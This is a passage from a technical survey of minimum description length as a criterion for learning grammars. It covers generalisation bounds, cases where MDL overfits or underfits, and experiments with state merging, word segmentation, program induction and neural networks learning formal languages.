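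The result also depends on whether repeated sentences count as new evidence. The scores above count each sentence type once. When Perfors and colleagues counted every repetition, a grammar without nested phrases scored best, much as repetition helped the list overtake the toy grammar. They therefore tried a model in which speakers sometimes build a new sentence and sometimes reuse a stored one, such as *How's it going?* A context-free grammar scored best again, because the stored sentences accounted for much of the repetition that the grammar previously had to explain.

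### Nativist objections

Some nativists, who hold that children are born with knowledge specific to language, reply that the decisive evidence is still too rare. Julie Legate and Charles Yang estimated that questions like the one about the smiling boy make up between 0.045% and 0.068% of the sentences in two collections of speech to children. They compared this rate with the rate of evidence for other rules that children learn at about the same age and concluded that it was probably too low. Perfors and colleagues answer that the comparison leaves out indirect evidence. Their results support this, because the learner chose between whole grammars and needed no such questions.

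Robert Berwick and Chomsky object that studies of this kind miss the original puzzle, which was why the rules that turn statements into questions refer to nested phrases. Linguists had always taken the phrases themselves for granted. Perfors and colleagues accept that their grammars contain no rules for moving words. They defend the narrower claim that a learner able to represent both kinds of grammar need not start with a preference for nested phrases, which leaves open where that ability comes from.

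The estimates for *wanna* and *that* give nativists a better argument. Stephen Crain and Diane Lillo-Martin had called the restriction on *wanna* a prime candidate for innate knowledge, and under Hsu and Chater's assumptions no child could learn it from the sentences alone. Yet most young adults know both restrictions. Hsu and Chater suggest that people might instead learn a more general rule that applies more often, or use clues from intonation and the situation. Children seem to find the rule about *that* difficult. In a 2002 study by Virginia Gathercole, most fifth-graders could not pick out sentences that used the word wrongly.

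Perkins (2020) criticises the assumption, shared by Chomsky's early theory and many of these models, that a child receives all the data at once and then picks a grammar. Real children have to learn from each sentence using whatever grammar they have at the time. A two-year-old who cannot yet find the verb's object in *I donated some money to the museum* gains no evidence about *donate* from hearing it, so the number of sentences a child can learn from may be far smaller than the number in a corpus. Perkins points out that this problem arises however much knowledge is innate, since any theory has to explain how children connect what they already know with what they hear.

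## Whether short grammars generalise better

The grammar with the shortest total description summarises what a learner has already heard. Whether it also does well on new sentences depends on how the sentences arise and what counts as an error.

### A bound on future errors

Suppose a learner hears the beginning of a sentence and uses a grammar to guess the next word. The guess is right or wrong, and the learner finds out by listening on. The grammar's sample error is its share of wrong guesses on n examples, and its true error is the probability of a wrong guess on a new one. If all the examples, old and new, come independently from the same source, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

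true error ≤ sample error + √((|G| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

for every grammar at once. Computer scientists call this an Occam bound.

The proof divides the risk δ among the grammars. For a single grammar fixed before the sample, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the true error exceeds the sample error by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2nε²). When ε is the square root above, that limit equals δ × 2^-|G|. The limits for all the grammars sum to at most δ by the Kraft inequality, so the probability that any grammar's true error exceeds its bound is at most δ. The bound therefore holds even if the learner chooses a grammar after hearing the sample.

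For δ = 0.05, the true error can exceed the sample error by at most:

| Length of grammar | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 36 bits | 0.037 | 0.0037 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| 100,000 bits | no guarantee | 0.19 |

The bound guarantees nothing once the square root reaches 1, at about 2.9 bits of grammar per example. A grammar that lists a separate sentence for every example, at 3 bits a letter, exceeds this limit, so it has no guarantee however well it fits.

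The limit on true error is tighter for a grammar that makes no mistakes on the sample. Yang and colleagues give it as (|G| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, which is 0.07 instead of 0.19 for a 1,000-bit grammar and 10,000 examples. It is tighter because a grammar with a true error above ε gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks quickly as n grows. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, use a sharper inequality that covers grammars with and without mistakes on the sample. If the 1,000-bit grammar errs on 10% of the sample, this inequality limits the excess of true error over sample error to about 0.15.

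The bound does not assume that the true grammar is short. If the language has no short grammar, short candidates will have high sample error and long ones will have weak guarantees, but the bound will still hold. It holds for any prefix code fixed before seeing the data, so a grammar with short written rules gets a stronger guarantee only if the code gives it a short codeword.

### Averaging and selecting

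The previous section's limit on extra bits for a learner who averages over programs has a counterpart for grammars with weights 2^-|G|. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for any grammar G*

−log (the sum of 2^-|G| × p(U|G)) ≤ |G*| − log p(U|G*)

The learner therefore needs at most |G*| bits (36 for the toy grammar) more than someone who knew G* from the start. This bound holds even if the utterances aren't independent and G* isn't the true grammar.

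The same limit applies to a two-part message, because the sender picks the shortest one and the message that names G* is among the options. But the sender chooses the message after hearing all the utterances. A learner who has to predict each utterance as it comes, using one grammar at a time, can do far worse.

Poland and Hutter compare three prediction methods by adding up each method's expected squared errors over an infinite sequence. They assume that the true distribution is among the candidates, with weight w. The sum is at most ln(1/w) for averaging, 1/w + ln(1/w) for the dynamic method, which repeats the search for every possible continuation, and 21/w for the static method, which predicts from the current best hypothesis. If w is 2^-36, these upper limits are about 25 for averaging, 69 billion for the dynamic method and 1.4 trillion for the static method.

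One of their examples shows that such large errors can occur. Take 1,000 hypotheses with equal weights. One predicts an endless row of 1s, and each of the others predicts a different number of 1s (from none to 998) and then 0s forever. The data are all 1s. At each of the first 999 steps, exactly one of the hypotheses that still fit the data predicts a 0. The dynamic method compares the best hypothesis that predicts a 0 with the best that predicts a 1. Their weights are equal, so it gives each symbol a probability of 1/2, and its squared errors add up to about 500. The averaging learner uses all the hypotheses that still fit, so it gives 0 a probability of 1/1000 at first, then 1/999, and so on up to 1/2. Its squared errors add up to 1.3.

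The large bounds are less alarming when the data are independent. Poland and Hutter describe a set of biased coins for which the total error of MDL is also proportional to 1/w, but the error at step n falls like 1/n for a very long time. The total is large only because the small errors continue for so long. According to later work they cite, independent data always behave this well if the weights fall off fast enough.

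### Consistency

A method is consistent if its choice converges on the true distribution as the sample grows. Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved in 1991 that two-part MDL is consistent for independent data, under conditions that Grünwald and Roos summarise. The prior must give enough weight to distributions close to the true one, and the sum of 2^(-η|G|) over all grammars must be finite for some η below 1.

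The second condition is slightly stricter than the Kraft inequality, which is the case η = 1. The 3-bit code meets it for any η above 0.87, because 8^η then exceeds 6. A code whose very long codewords bring its Kraft sum to 1 can fail the condition, but multiplying all its lengths by a weight even slightly above 1 makes it meet the condition.

Barron and Cover also bounded the speed of convergence with a quantity they called the index of resolvability. It is the smallest value, over all grammars, of |G|/n plus the average number of extra bits per utterance that G needs compared with the true distribution. If the toy grammar is the source, the index after 100 utterances is at most 36/100, or 0.36 bits. If the source is a grammar of 100,000 bits, a short approximation does better than the source grammar at 100 utterances, and a longer grammar becomes worthwhile only as n grows.

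Consistency concerns the long run, and in a finite sample the worse theory can have the shorter total. For example, if the list of four sentences is the true grammar, MDL still selects the toy grammar until the learner has heard about 72 sentences, by the previous section's count. Yet a sample with ten of each sentence in random order is less typical of the toy grammar than of the list. The toy grammar's code takes 100 bits for the data, and the list's takes 80. The best possible description of the sample is about equally long whichever grammar the receiver has, so the toy grammar's code exceeds it by 20 bits more than the list's does. Information theorists call this excess the randomness deficiency.

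The two measures can diverge even in a single step of a search. A program that learns a finite-state automaton by merging states may find a merge that shortens the total description but makes the data less typical of the automaton, and a learner guided only by code length would accept that merge.

### Structural risk minimisation

De Marcken justified MDL by its resemblance to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's structural risk minimisation, which has stronger theoretical support. In Vapnik's method, the learner arranges hypotheses into a series of increasingly large classes. A small class may contain nothing close to the truth, but the learner is more likely to pick a hypothesis that fits the sample by luck when the class is large. The learner chooses the class that minimises the sum of these two sources of error, and so moves to larger classes as evidence accumulates.

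Vapnik's theory measures the size of a class by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of examples that its members can label in every possible way. For grammars that label strings as sentences or non-sentences, the class with codewords of k bits or fewer has a VC dimension of at most k, though it may be much lower. This is because the class contains at most 2^k grammars, and labelling d strings in all 2^d ways takes at least 2^d grammars.

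De Marcken saw an obstacle to using Vapnik's method for language. A child can't choose which class human grammars belong to. But a child can learn part of a grammar first. A learner restricted to a lexicon of one word might choose *the*, and with more text it could choose ten words and keep *the* among them. (It might also choose *howareyoutoday* and have to abandon it later.) In practice, the VC dimension of each class and its expected fit to the language are extremely hard to calculate, so de Marcken used MDL as a substitute and pointed out three parallels:

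- The VC dimension of many classes grows roughly in proportion to the number of free parameters, and so does the number of bits needed to write the parameters down. Penalising |G| therefore penalises large classes.
- Within a class of suitable size, the hypothesis that fits the evidence best will generalise well if there is enough evidence. The term −log p(U|G) favours that hypothesis.
- As utterances accumulate, the data term comes to outweigh |G|, which increases the incentive to move to a richer class.

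These parallels make MDL plausible, but they do not establish that one bit of grammar should count the same as one bit of data. De Marcken acknowledges that MDL does not balance the two in the theoretically optimal way and does not guarantee the best generalisation.

### Too few parameters

De Marcken argued that MDL, as commonly used, tends to yield fewer parameters than would generalise best. He attributed this to the prior 2^-|G|, which favours extreme simplicity.

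For example, the MDL learner in the previous section adopted a 30-bit restriction after 198 relevant sentences. Suppose linguists had found such a restriction in one language out of eight. The prior odds against it would then be 7 to 1, or 2.8 bits, and 19 sentences would be enough to adopt it. The MDL learner underfits for the other 179 sentences because the length of a rule in symbols is a poor guide to how common it is.

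Until the learner adopts a rule that takes 30 bits to state, lacking that rule has added fewer than 30 bits to the encoding of the data. But a language has thousands of words and constructions, and if the learner is late with each of them, the extra bits can add up to a large total.

### When no grammar is true

Theorists have found the opposite fault, overfitting. Grünwald lists automatic protection against overfitting among the attractions of MDL, but in 2004 he and John Langford proved that if none of the hypotheses is true, MDL can keep overfitting however much data there is. Zhu and Srebro worked out how severe the overfitting can be when the learner predicts yes-or-no labels. In their version, the description length is the length of the hypothesis, multiplied by a weight λ, plus the length of a list of the examples that the hypothesis gets wrong. Ordinary MDL has λ = 1.

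In a version of their worst case, the answer to each question is yes or no with equal probability, and the learner sees infinitely many clues. Clue 0 matches the answer 90% of the time. Every other clue matches it 75% of the time, independently of the other clues given the answer. Each hypothesis predicts the answer from a single clue. Clue 0's codeword is 3.3 bits long, and clue i's is about log i bits.

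A weaker clue matches all n answers by luck with probability 0.75^n, so the learner can expect to find a perfect match among roughly the first (4/3)^n clues. Naming that clue takes about 0.415n bits, while listing the 10% of answers that clue 0 gets wrong takes about 0.469n bits. With 1,000 examples, the totals are about 415 and 469 bits, ignoring smaller terms, so MDL picks the weaker clue, which will get about a quarter of new answers wrong. More data doesn't help, because the learner can expect to find another weaker clue that matches every answer in the larger sample by luck.

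This is compatible with the Occam bound, which allows a true error of up to 29% for a 415-bit hypothesis that makes no mistakes on 1,000 examples. A learner who instead minimised the sample error plus √(|G|/n), as in structural risk minimisation, would choose clue 0, which scores 0.16, over the 415-bit hypothesis, which scores 0.64.

Zhu and Srebro's formula gives the highest error that MDL can end up with, however large the sample, when the best hypothesis has an error of 10%:

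| Weight on the hypothesis | Highest error in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 10 | 11% |

For a weight of 1, Grünwald and Langford had already shown that the error could reach 23%. No fixed weight brings it down to 10% in the worst case. The weight has to grow with the sample, and a good choice is about √(n/(|G*| + log n)), where n is the number of examples and |G*| is the length in bits of the best hypothesis, G*. If G* is 1,000 bits long, the weight should be about 3 for 10,000 examples and 31 for a million. If the weight grows as fast as the sample, or faster, the learner can keep choosing the hypothesis with the shortest codeword and do hardly better than guessing.

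### Why the truth has to be among the candidates

If one of the candidate hypotheses is true, a false one will rarely beat it by fitting the data better by chance. If the data come from a distribution P, the probability that a rival fixed in advance encodes them in at least K fewer bits than P does is at most 2^-K. (Under P, the ratio of the rival's probability to P's averages at most 1, so it reaches 2^K with probability at most 2^-K.) Grünwald and Roos call this the no-hypercompression inequality. The prior 2^-|G| matches this bound exactly, because a rival that takes K more bits to describe must encode the data in at least K fewer bits to win.

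Clue 0 is the best hypothesis, but it isn't true. Its code treats its mistakes as random, although the other clues contain information about them. A weaker clue beats it by 0.469n bits on the data with probability 2^(-0.415n), which is far higher than the inequality would allow if clue 0 were true. If the mistakes were random, MDL with weight 1 would converge on the best hypothesis, although Zhu and Srebro note that no single sample size would be enough for every prior and every source.

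The failure also occurs outside artificial examples. Grünwald and Roos report that Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found it in 2017 in ordinary linear regression, where MDL could choose very bad models until the sample was quite large, even with finitely many models. Rianne de Heide had found it in regression with real data the year before. The proposed repair raises every likelihood to a power η below 1, which affects the choice of grammar in the same way as multiplying |G| by 1/η. The right η depends on the data, and standard MDL can't estimate it, so Grünwald developed a separate procedure called Safe Bayes.

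The warning applies to grammars that treat utterances as independent, since none of them is exactly true of real speech.

### Too strong or too weak

De Marcken thought the penalty on long grammars was too strong, while these theorems imply that it should be stronger. Both can be right, because the theorems describe the worst case over all codes and sources. That case occurs only when so many competing grammars have short codewords that one of them fits the data by chance.

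The 3-bit code has room for more grammars than can be written, because each extra symbol divides the prior by eight but multiplies the number of possible grammars by at most six. It therefore already penalises length as much as a code with no unused codes would with a weight of 1.16 (log 8 divided by log 6). Many of the possible grammars also generate the same language as another grammar, or nothing at all, so fewer distinct languages could fit the data by chance.

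Zhu and Srebro describe a 2023 result on program length that supports the same conclusion. The result, by Naren Manoj and Srebro, concerns a learner that always picks the shortest program that fits every example, noise included. Such a learner can be wrong almost every time with an arbitrary code, but when the code is program length and there is 10% noise, its error stays below about 28% in the long run. A theorem about all possible codes can therefore be much too pessimistic about a particular one, so the best weight for grammars should be found by testing.

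### Compression and neural networks

Neural networks can have more parameters than training examples and still predict well. This is compatible with the Occam bound, which depends on the length of a codeword, because a network with many parameters can have a short one. Grünwald and Roos describe one explanation, which is that training often ends in a region where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the fit, so a few digits of each parameter are enough.

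The simple bound cannot be applied directly to language models because it covers only losses with a known maximum, and a word to which the model gives almost no probability produces an almost unlimited loss. *Requential Coding* (2026) uses smoothed predictions and a new code for networks based on self-generated training data. Among models trained on the same 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words), larger models had better guarantees and also performed better on new text. Bounds based on rounding the parameters were competitive only for small models trained for unusually long. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the model with a hypothesis from a finite set and adds the loss that the replacement causes. The logarithm of the number of hypotheses then takes the place of |G| ln 2.

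*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* tests the link experimentally using prequential regret, the extra bits a network needs to encode the training labels while it is still learning. Across 540 image classifiers, this regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error. The correlation was only 0.08 for an estimate of the information the parameters hold about the training data.

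The correlation is better evidence than the accompanying theorem. The theorem's bound for deterministic training includes the bits needed to specify which examples were in the training set. A hypothesis with that many bits could encode the training examples, label them all correctly and label every test example wrongly, so the bound as stated never excludes a test error of 100%.

Other researchers look for a preference for simplicity in training itself. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small already acts as a strong prior for short programs. Sterkenburg sees little meaning in treating a neural network's preference for simplicity as a stand-in for Solomonoff's prior, because every computable predictor favours simplicity by some measure.

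### New sentences of a different kind

All these guarantees assume that new examples resemble the old ones. To study what happens when this assumption fails, Yang and colleagues trained small transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One model had access to the whole written calculation, and the other only to the part it was working on. Both were nearly perfect on new expressions whose calculations were at most as long as those in training. On longer calculations, the first model's accuracy fell sharply, while the second stayed accurate except on the very longest. The first model could use shortcuts, such as copying a number elsewhere in the calculation that, in training, happened to equal the answer.

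A preference for short descriptions can encourage shortcuts. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the learner must recognise strings of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. A learner that has seen every string of up to four symbols, correctly labelled, has only two positive examples, 01 and 0011, so a rule that accepts just those two fits the data perfectly. If that rule is shorter than the general one, MDL selects it, and the learner wrongly rejects 000111.

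With a and b in place of 0 and 1, the 3-bit code happens to favour the general rule, since S → aSb | ab takes 27 bits and S → ab | aabb takes 30. But if the learner has seen only strings of up to three letters, it will choose S → ab, which accounts for them and takes only 15 bits. More strings of those lengths would never correct this mistake, but a single aabb would.

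## What learners built on the criterion have learned

The criterion ranks grammars, but a learner still has to find a good one. Horning's 1969 procedure tries grammars one by one and is certain to reach the best one in finite time, but Stolcke and Omohundro note in *Hidden Markov Model Induction by Bayesian Model Merging* that it is infeasible in practice. The 3-bit code allows up to 363 million ways to write a grammar of 12 symbols, the length of the toy grammar, and about 8 × 10^17 ways to write one of 24 symbols.

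Working learners therefore search only a tiny fraction of the possible grammars, so their results test the search as well as the criterion. When a learner ends up with the wrong grammar, the search missed the right one if the right one has the shorter total length, but a better search would not have helped if the wrong grammar's total is shorter.

### Merging states

Stolcke and Omohundro's program starts with a model that lists the sample and keeps making the merge that gives the highest posterior, until every merge would lower it. Here is how it learns a hidden Markov model from the strings ab and abab:

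1. The first model has a separate path for each string, with one state per letter. It picks either path with probability 1/2, so the sample has probability 1/4. The model generates no other strings.
2. The program merges the two states that produce the opening a, and then the two that produce the b after it. Both strings now start along the same path, and the model decides after the first b whether to stop. The sample still has probability 1/4, but the model has two states fewer.
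3. The program merges the two remaining b states. The sample passes through the merged state three times, stopping twice and going on once, so the model now stops there with probability 2/3. This gives ab a probability of 2/3 and abab 2/9, and the sample's probability falls to 4/27, a loss of 0.75 bits. In return, the model has become smaller and can generate ababab and all longer repetitions.
4. The program merges the two remaining a states, which costs nothing. Two states are left.
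5. Merging these two would leave a single state that produces a and b equally often. The sample would become 432 times less probable, a loss of 8.8 bits, so the program stops.

The exact prior hardly matters in this example, because any prior that values removing a state at between 0.75 and 8.8 bits leads to the same model.

The usual alternative, the Baum–Welch algorithm, works with a fixed number of states. It starts from random probabilities and adjusts them until no small change makes the sample more probable. Stolcke and Omohundro compared the two methods on a language in which any number of c's stand between two a's or two b's, so the first and last letters always match. From the eight most probable strings, merging found the correct model with six states. Given six states and the same strings, Baum–Welch failed to learn that the letters match, even in the best of ten attempts. With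 20 random strings, its best attempt learned the match and predicted new strings slightly better than the merged model did, but its worst attempt did not learn it. Baum–Welch could therefore represent the match, but whether it learned it depended on the starting probabilities.

These experiments provide little evidence about the prior 2^-|G| itself. Stolcke and Omohundro first used a prior based on description length, with hand-tuned constants. They then found that the Dirichlet prior on the probabilities already favoured small models strongly enough, and ran the experiments without an explicit penalty on size.

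Stolcke and Omohundro also applied the method to recorded speech, to learn the different ways people pronounce a word. The merged models predicted new pronunciations slightly better than Baum–Welch models that had about twice as many transitions. In a system for understanding speech, the merged models reduced the share of wrongly recognised words to 32.1%, from 40.6% for a version that stored one pronunciation per word.

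### Nested rules need a longer search

Merging alone cannot discover that phrases nest inside one another. For context-free grammars, Stolcke and Omohundro therefore add a second operation, chunking, which introduces a new placeholder for a sequence of symbols. Suppose that the sample is ab, aabb and aaabbb, and that the spare codeword in the 3-bit code stands for a third placeholder, C:

| Step | Grammar | Bits for grammar | Bits for data | Total |
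|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the sample | S → ab or aabb or aaabbb | 51 | 4.8 | 55.8 |
| Chunk ab as B | S → B or aBb or aaBbb, B → ab | 54 | 4.8 | 58.8 |
| Chunk aBb as C | S → B or C or aCb, B → ab, C → aBb | 57 | 4.8 | 61.8 |
| Merge C with S | S → B or aBb or aSb, B → ab | 48 | 5.5 | 53.5 |
| Merge B with S | S → ab or aSb | 27 | 6 | 33 |

The final grammar saves almost 23 bits, but the total has to rise by 6 bits first, so a program that accepted only immediate improvements would keep the list. With five strings instead of three, both chunking steps would save bits straight away, because each new placeholder would replace more copies of its sequence.

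To get past such obstacles, Stolcke and Omohundro's program can keep several promising grammars at once (three to ten in their experiments) and keep searching for a while when none of them improves. It recovered all eight grammars from an earlier study by Craig Cook and colleagues, using 5 to 25 different strings for each. It also learned the palindromes, which the earlier program could not learn.

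Results on natural text were mixed. Stolcke and Omohundro blame sparse data, since many constructions appear too rarely to support the right generalisation. They also describe a problem that no search method could fix. A context-free grammar needs separate singular and plural rules to make verbs agree with their subjects. These extra rules can make a grammar that divides sentences into the correct phrases so long that a preference for short grammars favours one that divides them incorrectly.

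### Adding rules to a small grammar

Chen's search starts from the opposite end, with a grammar that treats a sentence as a string of unrelated words and can therefore generate anything. The program then adds rules that shorten the total description length. For example, after reading *Bob talks slowly* and *Mary talks slowly*, it may introduce a symbol for *talks slowly*. It considers a new rule only if something in the current sentence suggests it, and it estimates the effect on the likelihood without analysing the earlier sentences again. When the search ends, the Inside–Outside algorithm, the counterpart of Baum–Welch for context-free grammars, adds a fixed number of new symbols and adjusts the rule probabilities.

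Chen compared this program with two standard methods. One was the Inside–Outside algorithm on its own, starting from random probabilities for every possible rule over a fixed set of symbols. The other was the n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it. Each method had 4,500 sentences to learn from, and Chen measured how many bits per word it then needed for 500 new ones. The sentences came from a small hand-written grammar of English, from a larger grammar based on the *Wall Street Journal*, and from the newspaper itself with each word replaced by its part of speech. Chen gives these results in the 1996 thesis, which also tests an extended version of the program with more ways to change a grammar:

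| Method | Small grammar | Newspaper-based grammar | Real newspaper text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar that produced the sentences | 2.30 | 4.13 | unknown |
| Chen's program, extended | 2.31 | 4.41 | 3.13 |
| Chen's program, basic | 2.38 | 4.41 | 3.12 |
| Best n-gram model | 2.46 | 4.61 | 3.00 |
| Inside–Outside alone | 2.60 | 4.64 | 3.60 |

On the small grammar, the extended program came within 0.01 bits of the best possible result. Its most common symbols mostly stood for real phrases, such as *in Mary*, though one stood for fragments like *the boy at*. On real text, the n-gram model did better. Chen attributes this to words that habitually occur together, which are common in real text and which the n-gram model captures better.

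Chen's grammars were also compact. On the newspaper-based grammar, the program needed about 4,000 parameters to do slightly better than an n-gram model with 15,000. It took about 6,000 seconds, compared with 30,000 for Inside–Outside alone and 50 for the n-gram model.

The advantage over Inside–Outside is not clear evidence for the prior. Chen attributes it partly to the Bayesian criterion and partly to a better search, because a program that can add rules can still improve its grammar when adjusting the existing probabilities no longer helps. No experiment ran the same search without the prior. Both methods finish with the Inside–Outside algorithm, so the comparison is largely between a random starting point and one chosen with the criterion's help.

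### Words from text without spaces

De Marcken applied the criterion to a much larger sample, the Brown corpus, which contains about a million words of American English from 1961. He removed the spaces and punctuation, so a typical sentence began *thefultoncountygrandjurysaidfriday*. The program starts with a lexicon of single characters, then alternates between adding sequences estimated to shorten the total description length and deleting words that no longer save more bits than they take up.

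The lexicon builds longer words from shorter ones, storing *nationalfootballleague* as a combination of other entries, so long entries take few bits to describe. In a version of the experiment that kept the spaces, describing *pakistan* in the lexicon took about 47 bits, and its codeword took about 17. Using the codeword instead of spelling the word out from smaller pieces saved about 30 bits at each of its ten occurrences, a net saving of about 250 bits after subtracting the 47 for the entry.

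A lexicon that builds words from smaller parts could trap a search, because replacing one analysis of a word with another may take several steps that lengthen the description. De Marcken avoids this by storing each word as a plain string of letters and working out its parts again in every round. When *water* becomes common enough, *watermelon* can change from *wa-term-el-on* to *water-melon* in a single step.

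The program learned 26,026 entries from the unspaced Brown corpus. It then divided each sentence into nested units, which de Marcken compared with the original spaces. Units matched 90.5% of the words exactly and cut across the boundaries of only 1.7%. One such error split *infiltrated with neutrophils* into *infiltra*, *tedwith* and *neutrophils*. On four million characters of Chinese news, the figures were 96.9% and 1.3%.

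The first figure is generous because a word counts as found if it matches a unit at any level, and the program also proposes many units that are not words. However, it cannot propose every possible unit, because two units can overlap only if one contains the other. Most of the words it missed occurred only once or always within the same phrase, and a learner that minimizes bits gains little by storing those. The program found 65.5% of the words in a sample of only 4,000 speech sounds and 96.5% in 34,438 utterances of mothers' speech to children.

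The program found words as a by-product of compressing text. It reduced the Brown corpus with spaces to 2.09 bits per character, compared with 3.02 for the common program gzip. A variant that learned 42,668 words instead of 30,347 compressed its training text less well but encoded new text in 1.97 bits per character instead of 2.04. This result fits de Marcken's view that MDL tends to underfit.

De Marcken also tried the method on about 68,000 recorded sentences, most of them read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*. A speech recogniser first turned the recordings into sequences of sounds, with many errors. The resulting dictionary of 9,600 entries included recognisable versions of *president*, *computer* and *Goldman Sachs*.

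### Programs instead of grammars

In *One Model for the Learning of Language*, Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi let the learner consider any program. Each hypothesis is a program built from simple operations, such as joining two strings, inserting one string into another, flipping a weighted coin or running the program again from within itself. The prior is the probability of building the program by choosing these operations at random, so longer programs are less probable. For strings of a's followed by equally many b's (a^n b^n), the learner found a program that writes an a, runs itself again with probability 2/3, and then writes a b.

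The search makes random changes to programs and tends to keep those with a high posterior. To guide it, Yang and Piantadosi changed the likelihood. Ordinarily, a program that generates only a's gives the string aab zero probability, just like a program that gets everything wrong. Their version assumes that some letters at the end of a string may have been deleted and replaced, so a program that gets the beginning right receives partial credit.

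One learner built on the criterion learned most of the 56 formal languages it was tested on, often from fewer than ten strings. It achieved a nearly perfect score on a^n b^n c^n, which no context-free grammar can generate, from about ten strings. A learner that only memorised its input would have needed about 100,000. The learner also found a close approximation to a small English-like grammar from a few hundred strings of word categories.

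The prior affected which languages were easy to learn. The infinite language a, aa, aaa and so on took less data to learn than the finite language that stops at aaa, because a program without a limit is shorter. A learner that followed the subset principle would prefer the finite language. The prior also made some languages practically unlearnable, although the operations can express any computation. The learner had trouble with strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order, which are easy to describe in English but awkward to generate with the chosen operations.

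Critics objected that the learner acquires strings and not the structure behind them. In *Reply to Murphy and Leivada*, Piantadosi and Yang (2022) answer that it could not generalise as it does without structure, since its programs are equivalent to grammars and more powerful devices. In *Reply to Kodner et al.* (2022), they also correct the idea that the learner turns its hypotheses into context-free grammars, which could not generate several of the languages it learned. The program for a^n b^n supports their case, because its recursive calls nest as phrases do in a grammar. But the experiments scored each hypothesis by comparing its 25 most probable strings with those of the language, not by examining its structure, so a high score does not guarantee that a program is right about longer strings.

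### Neural networks and the training loss

A neural network that predicts the next symbol also assigns a probability to every string, so it can replace the grammar. Its numerical weights correspond to the rules. Standard training adjusts the weights to minimise −log p(U|G), the cross-entropy loss, often with an added penalty on large weights. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares.

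Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, asked whether this objective favours the right solution. They first built by hand a long short-term memory network (LSTM) that handles the language a^n b^n perfectly. An LSTM reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a small memory. In this network, one number in the memory goes up by one for each a and down by one for each b, and when it reaches zero, the network predicts the end of the string.

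They then trained networks of the same shape under 3,360 different settings. The best one, chosen on held-out strings, was correct up to n = 72, although its training strings had stopped at 21. From 73 on, it began to accept strings with one b too few. Here is how several objectives score the two networks, using the lowest value that Lan and colleagues found at or near each:

| Objective (lower is better) | Network built by hand | Best trained network |
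|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With L1 penalty, weight 0.1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| With L2 penalty, weight 0.1 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Cross-entropy barely distinguishes the two, because strings with more than 72 a's are so rare that mistakes on them hardly affect the score. Another network, trained without a safeguard against overfitting, scored 0.357, slightly better than the perfect one. It had fitted accidental frequencies in the sample, just as the list of four sentences did.

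The usual penalties, L1 and L2, make matters worse because they treat large weights as complex, and the network built by hand uses weights as large as 254 to keep parts of its memory fully open or shut. MDL counts the bits needed to write each weight as a fraction. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits, while 0.377, or 377/1000, takes 41, but an L1 or L2 penalty would penalize 0.377 less because it is slightly smaller. The trained network has many weights like 0.377, which account for most of its extra 1,960 bits.

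Lan and colleagues showed that MDL ranks the perfect network above the trained one and above its neighbours on a two-dimensional slice through the space of weights, but they did not train any network with MDL here. They acknowledge that a faulty network elsewhere could still have a better MDL score. However, their findings are consistent with an earlier proof, from 2023, by Nadine El-Naggar and colleagues that the weights a simpler type of network needs for exact counting do not minimise the standard losses.

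### Searching with |G| in the objective

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) searched for networks using an objective that included the length of the network's description. Ordinary training cannot do this because it relies on gradients, which show how a tiny change in each weight affects the loss. Each weight is written as a fraction, and a tiny change in its value can make the fraction much longer or shorter. The researchers therefore used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and lets those with better scores replace the others. Each run used 252 processor cores for up to two days.

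They chose six small languages, including matched brackets of one and two kinds, nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and a fragment of English with sentences like *dogs think that dogs sleep*. For each language they put a perfect network into the initial population and ran the search under different objectives. The table gives the percentage by which the selected network's code length for test strings exceeded the optimum:

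| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| a^n b^n c^n | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| English fragment | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

The small negative figure is possible because the test strings are only a finite part of the language. Without MDL, the search moved from the perfect networks to larger ones that fitted the training strings better but new strings worse. For the language with two kinds of bracket, the network selected under the L1 penalty took 1,629 bits to write down, compared with 579 for the perfect network. When the search could change only the weights, MDL still did best, but the differences on the first two languages almost disappeared.

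MDL did not always keep the perfect network either. For two kinds of bracket, it replaced the perfect 579-bit network with a 327-bit one that needed about 9 more bits to encode the training strings. This reduced the total description length by 243 bits, so the switch was correct by MDL's own standard, but the smaller network predicts test strings 2% less efficiently. For the English fragment, the selected network gave some grammatical sentences a probability of zero, and Abudy and colleagues had to replace such zeros with a tiny number to get a finite score. The search cannot have caused these errors, because the perfect networks were available from the start and had longer total description lengths.

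In a separate experiment, Abudy and colleagues applied ordinary gradient training to perfect networks for three of the languages. Test performance hardly changed without a penalty, but got worse each time with an L1 or L2 penalty, by up to about 4 percentage points. They used only one strength for each penalty, so a weaker one might have done less damage.

Starting with a perfect network tests the objective separately from the search, but it does not show that a learner would find such a network unaided. The genetic algorithm has found some of these networks, including the one for a single kind of bracket. Abudy and colleagues think larger networks will require faster searches of this kind or a substitute for |G| that works with gradient training.

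### A prior in the starting weights

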